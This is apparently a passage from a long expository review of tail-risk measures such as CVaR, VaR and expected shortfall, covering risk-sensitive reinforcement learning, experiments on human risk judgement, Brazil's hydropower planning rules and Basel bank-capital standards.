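The explanation is plausible for the 10% case but weaker for the 5% case. As Patel and Ruszczyński point out, discounting by 0.95 is equivalent, for a risk-neutral agent, to a 5% chance of destruction at each step. The risk-neutral robot was therefore trained for roughly that danger and should have had about the best possible mean. The cautious robot's 1.8% lead may reflect imperfect learning, the change in grid size or chance, and the results have no confidence intervals.

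The experiment also covers only N = 1 and N = 2. A third policy had a much worse mean in every setting, 61.8 even without destruction, but it follows a fixed threshold rule, so its results are not evidence about large batches. The simulations therefore did not test the theorem on the approach to the worst case. Patel and Ruszczyński have no convergence guarantee for their program, and it needs a simulator that can draw two next states from the same situation, while a robot at sea would see only one.

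### Why tail objectives need more data

An estimate of the mean return uses every run, but an estimate of the 10% CVaR depends mainly on the worst tenth. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean therefore takes roughly ten times as many runs, if returns vary about as much within the tail as they do overall. The literal minimum is even harder to estimate, because it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand outcome even once.

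Small batches make the problem worse. Suppose a program runs the protected plan 20 times and averages the two worst returns to estimate its 10% CVaR, whose true value is 7. There is an 82% chance that the batch contains no disaster, in which case the estimate is 20. If there is one disaster, the estimate is −45. A single batch would hardly ever give an estimate close to 7, so the program would have to average over many batches.

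*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes how this slows a common training method. The program collects a batch of runs and adjusts its policy using only the worst share of them, weighting each by how far its return falls below the estimated VaR. With 20 runs and a 10% tail, it ignores 18 of them. It learns little from successful runs, which earlier researchers called "blindness to success". If all the worst runs have the same return, none falls below the VaR and the program learns nothing.

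Luo and Delage combine the usual CVaR adjustment with a second one. CVaR is the average of the VaRs across the tail, so the second adjustment is meant to raise those VaRs. The objective stays the same, but the program can now learn about quantiles from every step of every run, including the good ones, because VaR has a valid backward equation. The program determines which quantile matters at each step by comparing the rewards received so far with the target return.

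They tested the method on three tasks, with 20 runs per update and ten repetitions:

- In a maze, the short route to the goal crosses a square whose reward has a mean of −1, like any other step, but a standard deviation of 30. A longer route avoids it.
- In a lunar landing game, landing on the right half of the ground adds a random reward with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100.
- In a task that requires balancing a pole on a cart, being to the right of a line adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 at every step.

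In the maze, the usual CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy because the worst runs had nearly identical returns during early exploration. A 2025 method that caps high returns reached the goal but did not always take the safe route. Luo and Delage's method quickly learned to take the safe route. In the landing game, it was the only method that came close to always landing on the left, and it had the highest 20% CVaR. In the balancing task, the usual method avoided the noisy region but learned slowly, while Luo and Delage's method was risk-averse and achieved a high return.

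Risk is easy to recognize in these tasks, but avoiding it need not reduce the expected return, because the noise added to the landing and balancing tasks has a mean of zero. The results therefore show that the program learns faster, but not how well it handles a real conflict between the mean and the tail. Luo and Delage excluded two walking simulations because it was unclear what cautious behaviour would be in them. They also don't know whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start.

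### Planning without samples

If the transition probabilities are known, a program can calculate the return distribution without sample runs. Mirzanejad and colleagues do this with a planner that divides each distribution into K slices of equal probability and stores the average return in each. Working backwards, the planner pools the slices from all possible next states, sorts them, and regroups them into K new slices for the current state. It then picks the action whose slices have the best risk score.

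Next, the planner calculates the return distribution of the resulting policy, up to a small rounding error. It tries changing one action at a time and keeps a change only if it improves the score for the whole run. It then reports the gap between the policy's score and an estimated upper limit on any policy's score. Mirzanejad and colleagues call the policy certified if this gap is small enough; otherwise, the planner doubles K and repeats the process.

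One of the paper's own tests shows a serious weakness in this certificate. In a betting game with ten rounds, a player starts with 5 units and can bet up to 5 each round. A bet of b wins b with probability 70%, wins 10b with probability 5%, and loses b otherwise. The cost is 100 minus the final wealth, and the aim is to minimize the average cost in the worst 20% of games. The planner's certified policy has a cost of 95 in every game, which means it never bets. The reported gap is about 10^−14.

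A better policy is easy to find. A player who bets one unit every round ends the worst fifth of games with about 6.7 units on average, a cost of about 93.3. An older planner by Rigter and colleagues scored 91.79, with a mean cost of 75.33.

The planner misses these policies because it evaluates each action by the tail of the remaining return, the fault already described in Théate and Ernst's method. A bet in the last round loses with probability 25%, so the worst 20% of outcomes are all losses and the planner does not bet. It then does not bet in the round before for the same reason, and so on back to the start. Over ten rounds, however, wins usually make up for losses. Changing one action at a time does not help either, because a single bet is unattractive unless the player also bets in other rounds.

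Mirzanejad and colleagues warn that their certificate holds formally only for the simplified problem with slices and is a diagnostic for the original one. In the betting game, this diagnostic indicates almost no loss even though a clearly better policy exists. Their scores for the policies do not depend on the certificate.

Those scores are better in an inventory problem, where a shop decides how much to order in each of ten periods. The planner's average cost in the worst 2% of runs was 373.26, compared with 386.49 and 386.92 for two older planners by Rigter and colleagues. Its mean cost was 250.29, compared with 286.18 and 250.38 for the older planners. The reported gap was still about 85.5.

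Mirzanejad and colleagues compared their planner with a 2025 distributional learning program on four five-by-five grids with slippery moves. The table gives the median difference, and positive numbers favour the planner.

| Tail size | Difference in CVaR | Difference in mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.58 | −10.08 |
| 5% | −4.42 | −10.96 |
| 10% | +7.16 | +6.11 |
| 25% | +5.02 | +2.82 |
| 50% | +9.42 | +9.47 |
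| 100% | +9.73 | +9.33 |

The planner's largest lead in CVaR is at a 100% tail, where the objective is the mean and ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy. Much of the planner's advantage may therefore come from using the transition probabilities, which the other program was not given.

The planner fell behind on both measures at the 1% and 5% tails. Narrow tails are difficult even without sampling, because the score depends on a tiny share of the possible runs. With 100 slices, a 1% tail is a single slice, and the planner needs many more slices to distinguish the returns within the tail.

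## Experiments on how people judge risk

Théate and Ernst measure risk by the worst returns. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people judge risk the same way by asking them which investments seem risky and by observing how they choose between gambles. People's ratings of risk depend more on how likely a loss is than on how bad it could be. When choosing between gambles, people give the worst outcome extra weight, but they rarely consider that outcome alone.

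### What people call risky

In *What drives risk perception?* (2020), Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues surveyed 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Each participant saw nine bar charts, each showing 200 simulated annual returns on an investment. They rated each investment from 1 to 7 on how risky it seemed and how likely they would be to invest in it.

The nine investments each had an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of either 16% or 32%. Some return distributions were symmetrical, some had a long tail of gains and others had a long tail of losses. Some also had more extreme returns than others with the same standard deviation.

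Doubling the standard deviation of the returns had almost no effect on the risk ratings. The professionals' ratings rose by 0.04 points and the laypeople's fell by 0.02, and neither change was statistically significant. The direction of the long tail mattered more. Compared with symmetrical returns, a long tail of gains raised the professionals' ratings by 0.42 points and the laypeople's by 0.35, while a long tail of losses lowered them by 0.26 and 0.23.

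A measure based on the lower tail would usually rank the investments in the opposite order. People may have called the investments with a long tail of losses safer because those investments lose money less often. When the average is fixed, a few very large losses have to be offset by many good returns. The probability of a loss explained 84.8% of the variation in the professionals' average ratings of the nine investments, and 78.7% in laypeople's. Holzmeister and colleagues did not test CVaR, but they tried other measures, including the maximum loss, the expected loss and VaR at two levels, and none predicted the ratings nearly as well.

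If people judged the three zero-mean gambles this way, they would call gamble C the riskiest, because it loses 1 nine times out of ten, and gamble B the safest, despite its 1% chance of losing 99. The survey did not include any gamble as lopsided as B, so people might still take a rare loss of that size into account.

The high percentages describe averages over thousands of people, and individuals disagreed widely. Once each person's own average rating is subtracted, differences between the nine investments account for only about 5% of the variation in the professionals' ratings and 3.5% in the laypeople's. The average pattern was still very similar in both groups and across countries, even though finance textbooks usually define risk as variance.

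The charts may have contributed to this result. It is fairly easy to see how many bars are left of zero, but hard to estimate a standard deviation or the average of the worst tenth. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on people's ability to see such differences. The participants also had no money at stake.

Doubling the standard deviation did not make investments seem riskier, but it made people less willing to invest, by 0.35 points for professionals and 0.26 for laypeople. Holzmeister and colleagues illustrate a possible explanation with two assets. One loses $5 with probability 25% and otherwise gains $10, and the other loses $8 with probability 25% and otherwise gains $11. Someone who equates risk with the chance of a loss will call them equally risky, but will still prefer the first if each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. A financial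 adviser who considered only what clients call risky would therefore miss the effect of standard deviation on their willingness to invest.

Surveys like this can show which measure best matches people's judgements, but not which measure is right. If most investors overlook a small chance of ruin, that is a reason to warn them about it, and the measure should still include it. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend that labels on financial products state the probability of a loss as well as the variance and the direction of the long tail. That could help investors even if the probability of a loss is a poor basis for choosing a policy.

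### Attention to the worst outcome

In 2016, Kameda and colleagues compared how people choose gambles for themselves with how they divide money among strangers (discussed in Kappes, Kahane and Crockett's 2016 commentary, *From risk to fairness*). Participants who gave priority to the person with the smallest share also tended to avoid lotteries with the lowest worst-case payoffs. Those who preferred the largest total tended to choose lotteries with the highest expected payoff. Both groups paid the most attention to the worst outcome. In both tasks, activity in a brain region associated with taking another person's perspective varied with the relative cost of that outcome.

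People can pay attention to the worst outcome without choosing by it. Kappes and colleagues point out that people who maximized the total also considered the worst-off person, but used the information differently. They also note that the experiments covered only a narrow range of cases, in which helping the worst-off person had a fairly small effect on the total. People might not follow maximin if it barely helped that person and cost the group most of its money.

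Kappes and colleagues suggest that people may instead follow prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The equivalent for gambles is expected utility with a concave utility function, which gives bad outcomes extra weight without making the choice depend only on the worst one.

Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues (2018), in *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, estimated how much weight people give to the minimum. Sixty people made 36 choices for themselves and 36 for an anonymous stranger. Each choice was between two lotteries with three equally likely payoffs. The payoffs were hidden behind boxes labelled low, medium and high, and participants could see each one only by holding the pointer over its box. Ogawa and colleagues assumed that people value a lottery at

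α × minimum payoff + (1 − α) × expected payoff.

This has the same form as Théate and Ernst's utility, except that α is now the weight on the worst outcome. Suppose one lottery pays 300, 400 or 500 and another pays 100, 500 or 900. The first is worth 400 − 100α and the second 500 − 400α, so a person prefers the first if α is above one third.

The average α was clearly above zero both when people chose for themselves and when they chose for a stranger, and the two averages did not differ significantly. Participants tended to look at the low payoffs first, but this tendency was weaker when they chose for a stranger. The results support an objective that combines the mean with bad outcomes better than they support pure maximin or the mean alone.

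Experiments with three equally likely payoffs can't show whether people care about the minimum itself or the lower tail. The worst payoff has a probability of one third, so the minimum equals the CVaR for every tail up to that size. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to vary the probability of the worst payoff.

Concern for the minimum can also be hard to distinguish from a dislike of variance, because both often favour the same option. Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, separated them in a task where people divided money among others. Participants did not choose the option with the largest total 73.2% of the time. A model that combined the mean with the minimum explained their choices better than a model of the mean and variance.

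A more recent study, *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (2026), concerns harm instead of money. Participants chose whether to harm one person or a group. Harming the group caused more harm in total but spared the individual from the most severe harm. On average, participants chose the group, as maximin recommends, on 59% of trials, which is significantly more than half but far from always. These results are only indirect evidence about risk, because the worst-off person in a group exists, whereas the worst outcome of a gamble may never happen.

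### A rule that starts with the minimum gain

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between gambles without weighing outcomes against probabilities. For gambles with two possible gains, their rule has three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
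2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

(In the first step, people round the tenth to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50.)

The heuristic starts with the minimum gain when the outcomes are gains, but when they are losses it starts with the smallest possible loss, which is a gamble's best outcome. It is therefore not generally a worst-case rule. The table compares it with maximin on four choices.

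| Choice | What decides it | Priority heuristic | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning 100, or a certain 95 | Minimum gains | Certain 95 | Certain 95 |
| 5% chance of winning 100, or a certain 5 | Maximum gains | Gamble | Certain 5 |
| 95% chance of losing 100, or a certain loss of 95 | Smallest losses | Gamble | Certain loss |
| 5% chance of losing 100, or a certain loss of 5 | Largest losses | Certain loss | Certain loss |

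The heuristic agrees with people's typical choices in all four cases, while maximin agrees in only two. Maximin fails to predict that people buy lottery tickets and that they often gamble to avoid an almost certain loss.

Brandstätter and colleagues also tested the heuristic on larger sets of published choices. It predicted the majority choice in all 14 problems from a classic study, 87% of 90 problems with five outcomes per gamble, and 89% of 56 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Maximin did no better than about chance in any of the three sets.

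However, these successes don't show that people follow the heuristic's steps, because other considerations often favour the same gamble. *One-reason decision making in risky choice?* (Hilbig, 2008) used gambles where the heuristic and these considerations favour different choices. In one pair, the first gamble offered 4,000 with probability 40% and 1,200 otherwise, and the second offered 3,150 with probability 50% and 950 otherwise. The minimum gains are too close to decide the choice, so someone following the heuristic would choose the second gamble because its minimum is less likely, even though the first has the higher minimum, maximum and mean.

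Hilbig gave 41 psychology students 36 pairs of gambles. In each pair, zero to three other considerations supported the same choice as the consideration that the heuristic uses.

| Other considerations that agreed | Choices that matched the heuristic |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 96% |
| Three | 96% |

If people used only one consideration, these percentages would be about the same. Participants also took longer to decide when the considerations conflicted. Hilbig then found the order of steps that best fitted each person. The original order was best for only one of the 41 participants, and an order that began with the minimum gains was best for ten. Even with each person's best order, the match ranged from 27% when no other consideration agreed to 96% when all of them did.

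Birnbaum (2008) tested the heuristic on gambles with nearly equal expected values, to answer critics who said earlier tests might have prompted people to use other rules. The results again contradicted the heuristic, as well as cumulative prospect theory, a leading theory that combines outcomes with distorted probabilities. The evidence against the heuristic therefore doesn't settle how people combine the minimum with the rest of the gamble.

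### Risk in the two-step task

These experiments involve single choices. Psychologists often study sequential choice with the two-step task, in which a participant makes two choices on each of 200 trials. The first choice is between two symbols. One symbol leads to screen A 70% of the time and screen B 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each screen offers two options, each of which gives either a reward or nothing, and the probabilities of a reward drift slowly over time.

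Researchers designed the task to distinguish planning from repetition. Suppose a participant picks a symbol, reaches the screen it leads to less often, and wins there. Someone who repeats whatever worked will pick the same symbol again, while someone who plans will switch, because the other symbol leads to that screen more often.

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) reanalysed the choices of 792 people who had done this task. The usual models assume that people compare the average rewards they expect. Gagne and Dayan replaced the average with CVaR and estimated a tail size for each person, from 10% to 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. After a penalty for its two extra parameters, the CVaR model fitted slightly better on average, but it was the better model for only 40.2% of participants. Many of those participants had estimated tails below 20%, which indicates strong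 risk aversion.

In the usual models, this caution had been mistaken for slow learning or a habit of repeating earlier choices. In a simulation, an agent picks option A six times, and then A stops giving rewards. An agent that chooses by the mean switches to option B on trial 10. More cautious agents switch on trial 11, 12 or 13, depending on the size of the tail. They wait because they have little experience of B, which makes its estimated reward more uncertain and its CVaR lower.

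This is partly aversion to model uncertainty, like the preference for an urn with known contents, because the participants do not know the reward probabilities. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their model does not separate this aversion from aversion to chance. The literal worst case cannot explain these choices, because every option can yield no reward.

Gagne and Dayan's model applies CVaR with the same tail size at each step to all future rewards, as Théate and Ernst's program does with VaR. Applying CVaR this way is not time consistent, so Gagne and Dayan compared it with two versions that are: nested CVaR and a precommitted version, which keeps to static CVaR by adjusting the tail size along the way. All three gave equivalent results for the 792 participants, because the task is too simple to distinguish them.

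They therefore simulated a grid in which the versions lead to different behaviour. An agent starts in the top row and can leave on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2. Any move can push it down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. Falling off the bottom costs 15. With an 18% tail, the agents behave as follows:

| Version of CVaR | At the start | After being pushed down |
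|---|---|---|
| Same tail size at every step | Heads right | Turns back to leave on the left |
| Precommitted | Heads right | Keeps heading right |
| Nested | Heads left | Keeps heading left |

The precommitted agent keeps going even in the bottom row, where it would head left if it started there. It tries to improve the worst 18% of runs as seen from the start, and runs that reach the bottom row are already among them. Its route may not be exactly optimal, because Gagne and Dayan calculated it with the risk-level method, which can miss the best policy.

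Gagne and Dayan suggest using such grids in experiments with people. They cite evidence that people take more risk after a loss only if the loss is not yet final. They would therefore expect people to stick to an early plan while their losses still seem reversible, and to reassess the risk once the losses seem final.

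## Tail-based risk rules in power planning and banking

A public body that makes the same kind of decision every month needs one definition of risk for everyone. Brazil's electricity planners adopted CVaR in 2013, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, adopted it in 2016. Bankers call it expected shortfall. Both bodies count costs or losses instead of rewards, so the worst outcomes are the highest numbers.

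### Saving water or burning fuel

Brazil's grid relies heavily on hydropower. Each month, planners decide how much electricity to generate from stored water and how much from thermal plants, which burn fuel. The water is free, but if they use too much and the next months are dry, an empty reservoir can lead to very expensive generation or power cuts. They can save water by buying more fuel now, but that money is wasted if heavy rain would have filled the reservoir anyway.

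Suppose planners can generate a unit of electricity this month either from fuel, at a cost of 90, or from stored water. There is a 10% chance that next month will be dry, in which case saved water would prevent a power cut costing 800. Otherwise the saved water is worth nothing. Its average value is 0.1 × 800 = 80, less than the 90 for fuel, so a planner who minimizes expected cost uses the water now.

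NEWAVE, the program that plans several years ahead, originally worked this way. CPAMP, a commission of Brazil's energy agencies, explains in *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias* (2013) that severe droughts affected the plan only through their contribution to the average, which did not guarantee protection in very dry years. CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), a study by the grid and market operators, reports that persistently low inflows could then leave the reservoirs far too low and force planners to run extra thermal plants.

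The fault may lie in the assumed cost of a power cut rather than in averaging. If a power cut cost 1,000 instead of 800, the saved water would be worth 100 on average, and even a planner who cares only about the average would save it.

### The rule adopted in 2013

After Brazil rationed electricity in 2001, planners added minimum storage levels to NEWAVE, with a penalty for falling below them. The program was still not cautious enough. From 2007, a government committee could order thermal generation that the program had not scheduled, but the market price did not include the cost of these orders. The orders also left more water in the reservoirs, which could make later prices artificially low. CPAMP warned that low prices gave buyers less reason to sign long-term contracts. The 2013 reform was therefore meant both to protect against drought and to make prices reflect the caution that the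 committee was already exercising.

A task force of about 60 specialists compared two methods. One added constraints to keep stored energy within a safe region. The other changed the objective to a weighted sum of expected cost and CVaR, the same form as Théate and Ernst's utility:

(1 − λ) × E[cost] + λ × CVaR_α[cost].

Here α is the size of the tail and λ is the weight on it. CPAMP chose a tail of 50% and a weight of 25%, written (50, 25). In the example, the saved water is worth 160 on average in the worst half of outcomes, so its value becomes 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 160 = 100. This is more than the fuel cost of 90, so planners now burn fuel and save the water.

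In CPAMP's simulations of one expansion plan, the yearly risk of a power shortage in the Southeast averaged 2.3% from 2012 to 2021 with no protection and 0.9% under (50, 25). That protection raised the first-year marginal cost of electricity from 83 to 178 reais per megawatt-hour, but the difference had disappeared by the fifth year. The storage constraints reduced the risk further, to between 0.3% and 0.4%. CPAMP still preferred CVaR, because in most tests it added the least fuel cost for each real saved on shortages, and also because of computing time.

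NEWAVE applies CVaR at every stage, which makes the risk measure nested. CPAMP warns that α is therefore not the fraction of whole runs that count as the worst cases.

### Revisions and current values

CT PMO/PLD (2026) lists four revisions since 2013. The rule multiplies a scenario's probability by (1 − λ) + λ/α if the scenario is inside the tail and by 1 − λ if it is outside. The last two columns of the table give these factors, which follow from the formula.

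| In force from | Tail | Weight on CVaR | Factor inside the tail | Factor outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| May 2017 | 50% | 40% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| January 2020 | 50% | 35% | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| January 2023 | 25% | 35% | 2.05 | 0.65 |
| January 2025 | 15% | 40% | 3.27 | 0.60 |

Under the current rule, the worst 15% of scenarios at each stage carry 49% of the total weight. The chance that twelve months in a row all fall in the worst 15% of that month's scenarios is about 1 in 8 billion, but the rule's weights raise it to about 1 in 5,000. If all the weight were on CVaR, this outcome would be weighted as certain. The weight on the mean therefore keeps the rule far from the literal worst case, even after many stages.

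The jump in 2025 came with a switch to a version of NEWAVE that represents the reservoirs in more detail. Miguel (2025) reports that CPAMP found the old pair of (25, 35) too permissive in this version. Brazil's energy ministry (MME) describes (15, 40) in the new version as equivalent to (25, 35) in the old one in *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* (2026), so the jump does not mean that planners became much more cautious. The same tail and weight can produce different amounts of caution in different models. Long-term expansion planning still uses the old version and the old pair.

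For the 2026 review, the operators tested weights from 30% to 50% with a 15% tail. They compared the thermal generation that the program scheduled with the amount required by separate storage curves. Those curves are also based on a tail measure, since they assume a very dry season that the grid operator derived from the worst 1% of 2,000 simulated inflow scenarios. On average, 35% was the lowest weight that met the requirement, and a weight of 40% exceeded it by about 6%.

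CT PMO/PLD also found that tails of 15%, 20% and 25% could produce similar results if the weight changed to compensate. The size of the tail is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a rule is unless we also know the tail's weight.

In one scenario, with inflows at 80% of their long-term average and well-filled reservoirs, raising the weight from 30% to 50% increased average thermal generation by 886 megawatts. Stored energy at the end of the period was only two percentage points higher, and the marginal cost in the Southeast rose by about 147 reais per megawatt-hour. Across four scenarios, the yearly costs passed on to consumers were 4.6 to 16.8 billion reais higher under the most expensive choice than under the cheapest, or about 2% to 6% of the distributors' expected revenue.

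The operators then held a public consultation. Of 45 replies, 29 favoured (15, 30), 11 favoured (15, 40), four favoured (15, 35) and one favoured (15, 25). Supporters of a lower weight argued that the current rule made electricity too expensive. Supporters of (15, 40) wanted a safety margin and stable rules. On June 10, 2026, the government committee kept (15, 40) for 2027. In December 2025, it had told the operators to preserve the existing level of caution, so the review was mainly a search for the pair closest to current practice.

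### The price of fewer shortages

*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer figures for the trade-off between cost and shortage. Its simulation covers 13 gas plants that back up offshore wind power in the United States. Every hour, the operator can raise or lower the plants' output by a limited amount. The cost includes fuel and a penalty for unmet demand, set at 30 times the price of fuel-based electricity.

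The table compares several policies with one that minimizes the average cost, over 17 years of data.

| Policy | Change in unmet demand | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize CVaR, worst 10% | −61% | +10.9% |
| Minimize CVaR, worst 1% | −85% | +34.9% |
| Minimize the average, with a yearly cap on unmet demand | −42% | +0.1% |
| Minimize the average, with shortages in at most 0.5% of hours | −33% | −0.1% |
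| Minimize the average, with no shortages in consecutive hours | −42% | +1.4% |

CVaR prevented the most shortages, but the direct limits prevented many of them at almost no extra cost. A designer who knows which harm matters may therefore do better to limit that harm than to make the whole objective more cautious. Khojaste and colleagues did not tighten the limits enough to prevent as many shortages as CVaR, so the comparison is incomplete.

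One limit reduced the total cost below that of the policy designed to minimize it, probably because Khojaste and colleagues fitted their model to data from 2006 to 2020 but also tested the policies on 2021 to 2023. Those last three years account for 43% of the unmet demand under the average-cost policy. During those years, the 10% CVaR policy cut unmet demand by 91% and raised the cost by only 0.2%. In the earlier years, it cut unmet demand by 38% and raised the cost by 14%. Caution about bad luck thus reduced unmet demand by a larger share, and for much less added cost, when the model was out of date, which fits the link between CVaR and altered probabilities.

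The model applies CVaR to the cost of a single hour rather than the return of a whole run, so two isolated hours of shortage count the same as a two-hour blackout. Khojaste and colleagues consider long outages much more harmful, so they also tested a limit on consecutive shortages. A plan with no shortages required a fourteenth plant.

Khojaste and colleagues also applied the method to a reservoir in New Zealand's Waitaki catchment. The more cautious policies burn fuel even when the reservoir is fairly full, much as Brazil's do. The policies are shown only as maps of what to do at each water level, without figures for cost or shortage. In wet months with high reservoirs, a small change in the water level could greatly change the recommended mix of water and fuel, which they suspect is a numerical problem.

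### Bank capital and expected shortfall

Banks hold capital to absorb losses, including losses on the bonds, shares and other assets they trade. *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* describes how the earlier Basel rules based the capital requirement on ten-day VaR at a 99% confidence level, which is the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 exposed the weakness of the old rules, under which banks had far too little capital for their trading risks (Financial Stability Institute, *Revised market risk framework*, 2017). The revised standard of January 2016 replaced VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The Basel Committee made the change because it found that VaR does not properly capture extreme losses.

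If losses have a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34, because the lower confidence level nearly offsets the stricter measure. With heavier tails, where extreme losses are more common, the gap is wider. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than VaR.

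In its reply to a Basel consultation, ISDA, the trade association for derivatives, included a section on the choice of level, or "appropriate percentile".

### The problem of backtesting

Supervisors backtest a bank's model by comparing its forecasts with later results. VaR is easy to check because losses should exceed the 99% VaR on two or three days out of 250 trading days. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it depends on the size of rare losses. The worst 2.5% of 250 days is only about six days, and a single large loss can dominate their average. In *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, the mathematician Paul Embrechts argues that regulators should keep VaR because nobody can properly backtest expected shortfall.

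Another difficulty is that expected shortfall is not elicitable, so supervisors have no error score for ranking two banks' forecasts. They can still test one bank's model, for example by comparing the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR with the model's forecast for those days, but they would need many years of data for a precise answer.

In response, regulators set capital by expected shortfall but kept VaR for backtesting, as *In-depth introduction* explains. These backtests can miss errors in the estimated size of rare losses. Suppose a bank sells protection against a disaster that has a 0.9% chance of happening, and wrongly believes that the disaster would cost it 100 instead of 1,000. Under expected shortfall, it would hold a tenth of the capital it needs. A VaR backtest would not detect the error, because the bank is right about how often the disaster happens.

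### Adoption by 2026

The Basel Committee expected countries to apply the new standard by January 2019 and later moved the date to January 2023. Where the standard applies, a bank can use either its own models, which use expected shortfall, or a standardised approach with a formula set by regulators. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that BMO and UBS chose the standardised approach. Many banks may therefore stop using VaR without using their own estimates of expected shortfall.

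The rules remain unsettled in several large markets:

- In the United States, regulators have proposed a version with no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.
- The United Kingdom was reviewing the US and EU proposals in April before finalising its own rules for internal models, according to Devasabai (2026), in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*.
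- The European Union granted temporary relief in June, but Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, found that it had done little to encourage banks to use internal models. In December, the European Commission was still working on permanent changes, as Wilkes (2026) reports in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

Risk managers expect US-inspired reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

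### Judging the rules by their results

Neither Brazil's power planners nor the Basel Committee chose the literal worst case, which would have been impractical for both. In Brazil, a longer or drier drought is always possible, so planning for the worst case would mean burning fuel whenever extra water might help. A bank that promises to deliver a share it does not own can lose an unlimited amount, because the share's price can keep rising, so no amount of capital would be enough. A tail measure avoids these extremes, but someone has to choose the size of the tail. Brazil and the Basel Committee chose it through consultation and compromise rather than deriving it from a principle.

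Experience since then offers little evidence on whether they chose well. Brazil's reservoirs were about 72% full at the end of May 2026, but that depends on rain, demand and new power plants as well as on the rule. *Aplicação do CVaR no Planejamento da Operação do Sistema Interligado Nacional* describes how operators ran more thermal plants, imported electricity and relaxed operating restrictions during the 2021 water crisis, when (50, 35) was in force. A more cautious rule might have saved more water beforehand, but thermal plants would also have burned more fuel in every year without a crisis.

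MME cites a large fall in the charges that pay for emergency generation as evidence that the current parameters work. But a more cautious program schedules more thermal generation itself, which moves the cost from those charges into the market price. The fall is good evidence that the program's schedules now match the committee's decisions more often, and so that the reform achieved its aim for prices, but it does not show that this level of caution is right.

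CPAMP came closest to a direct comparison by simulating 2011 and 2012 with the new rule. Storage was almost always higher in the Southeast, but it was lower in the Northeast in some months. The marginal cost was 50 to 150 reais per megawatt-hour higher in most weeks. Two years are too few to show how often the extra water would have prevented a shortage. Banking has the same difficulty, because expected shortfall matters most in rare crises, and banks also change what they hold in response to the rules.
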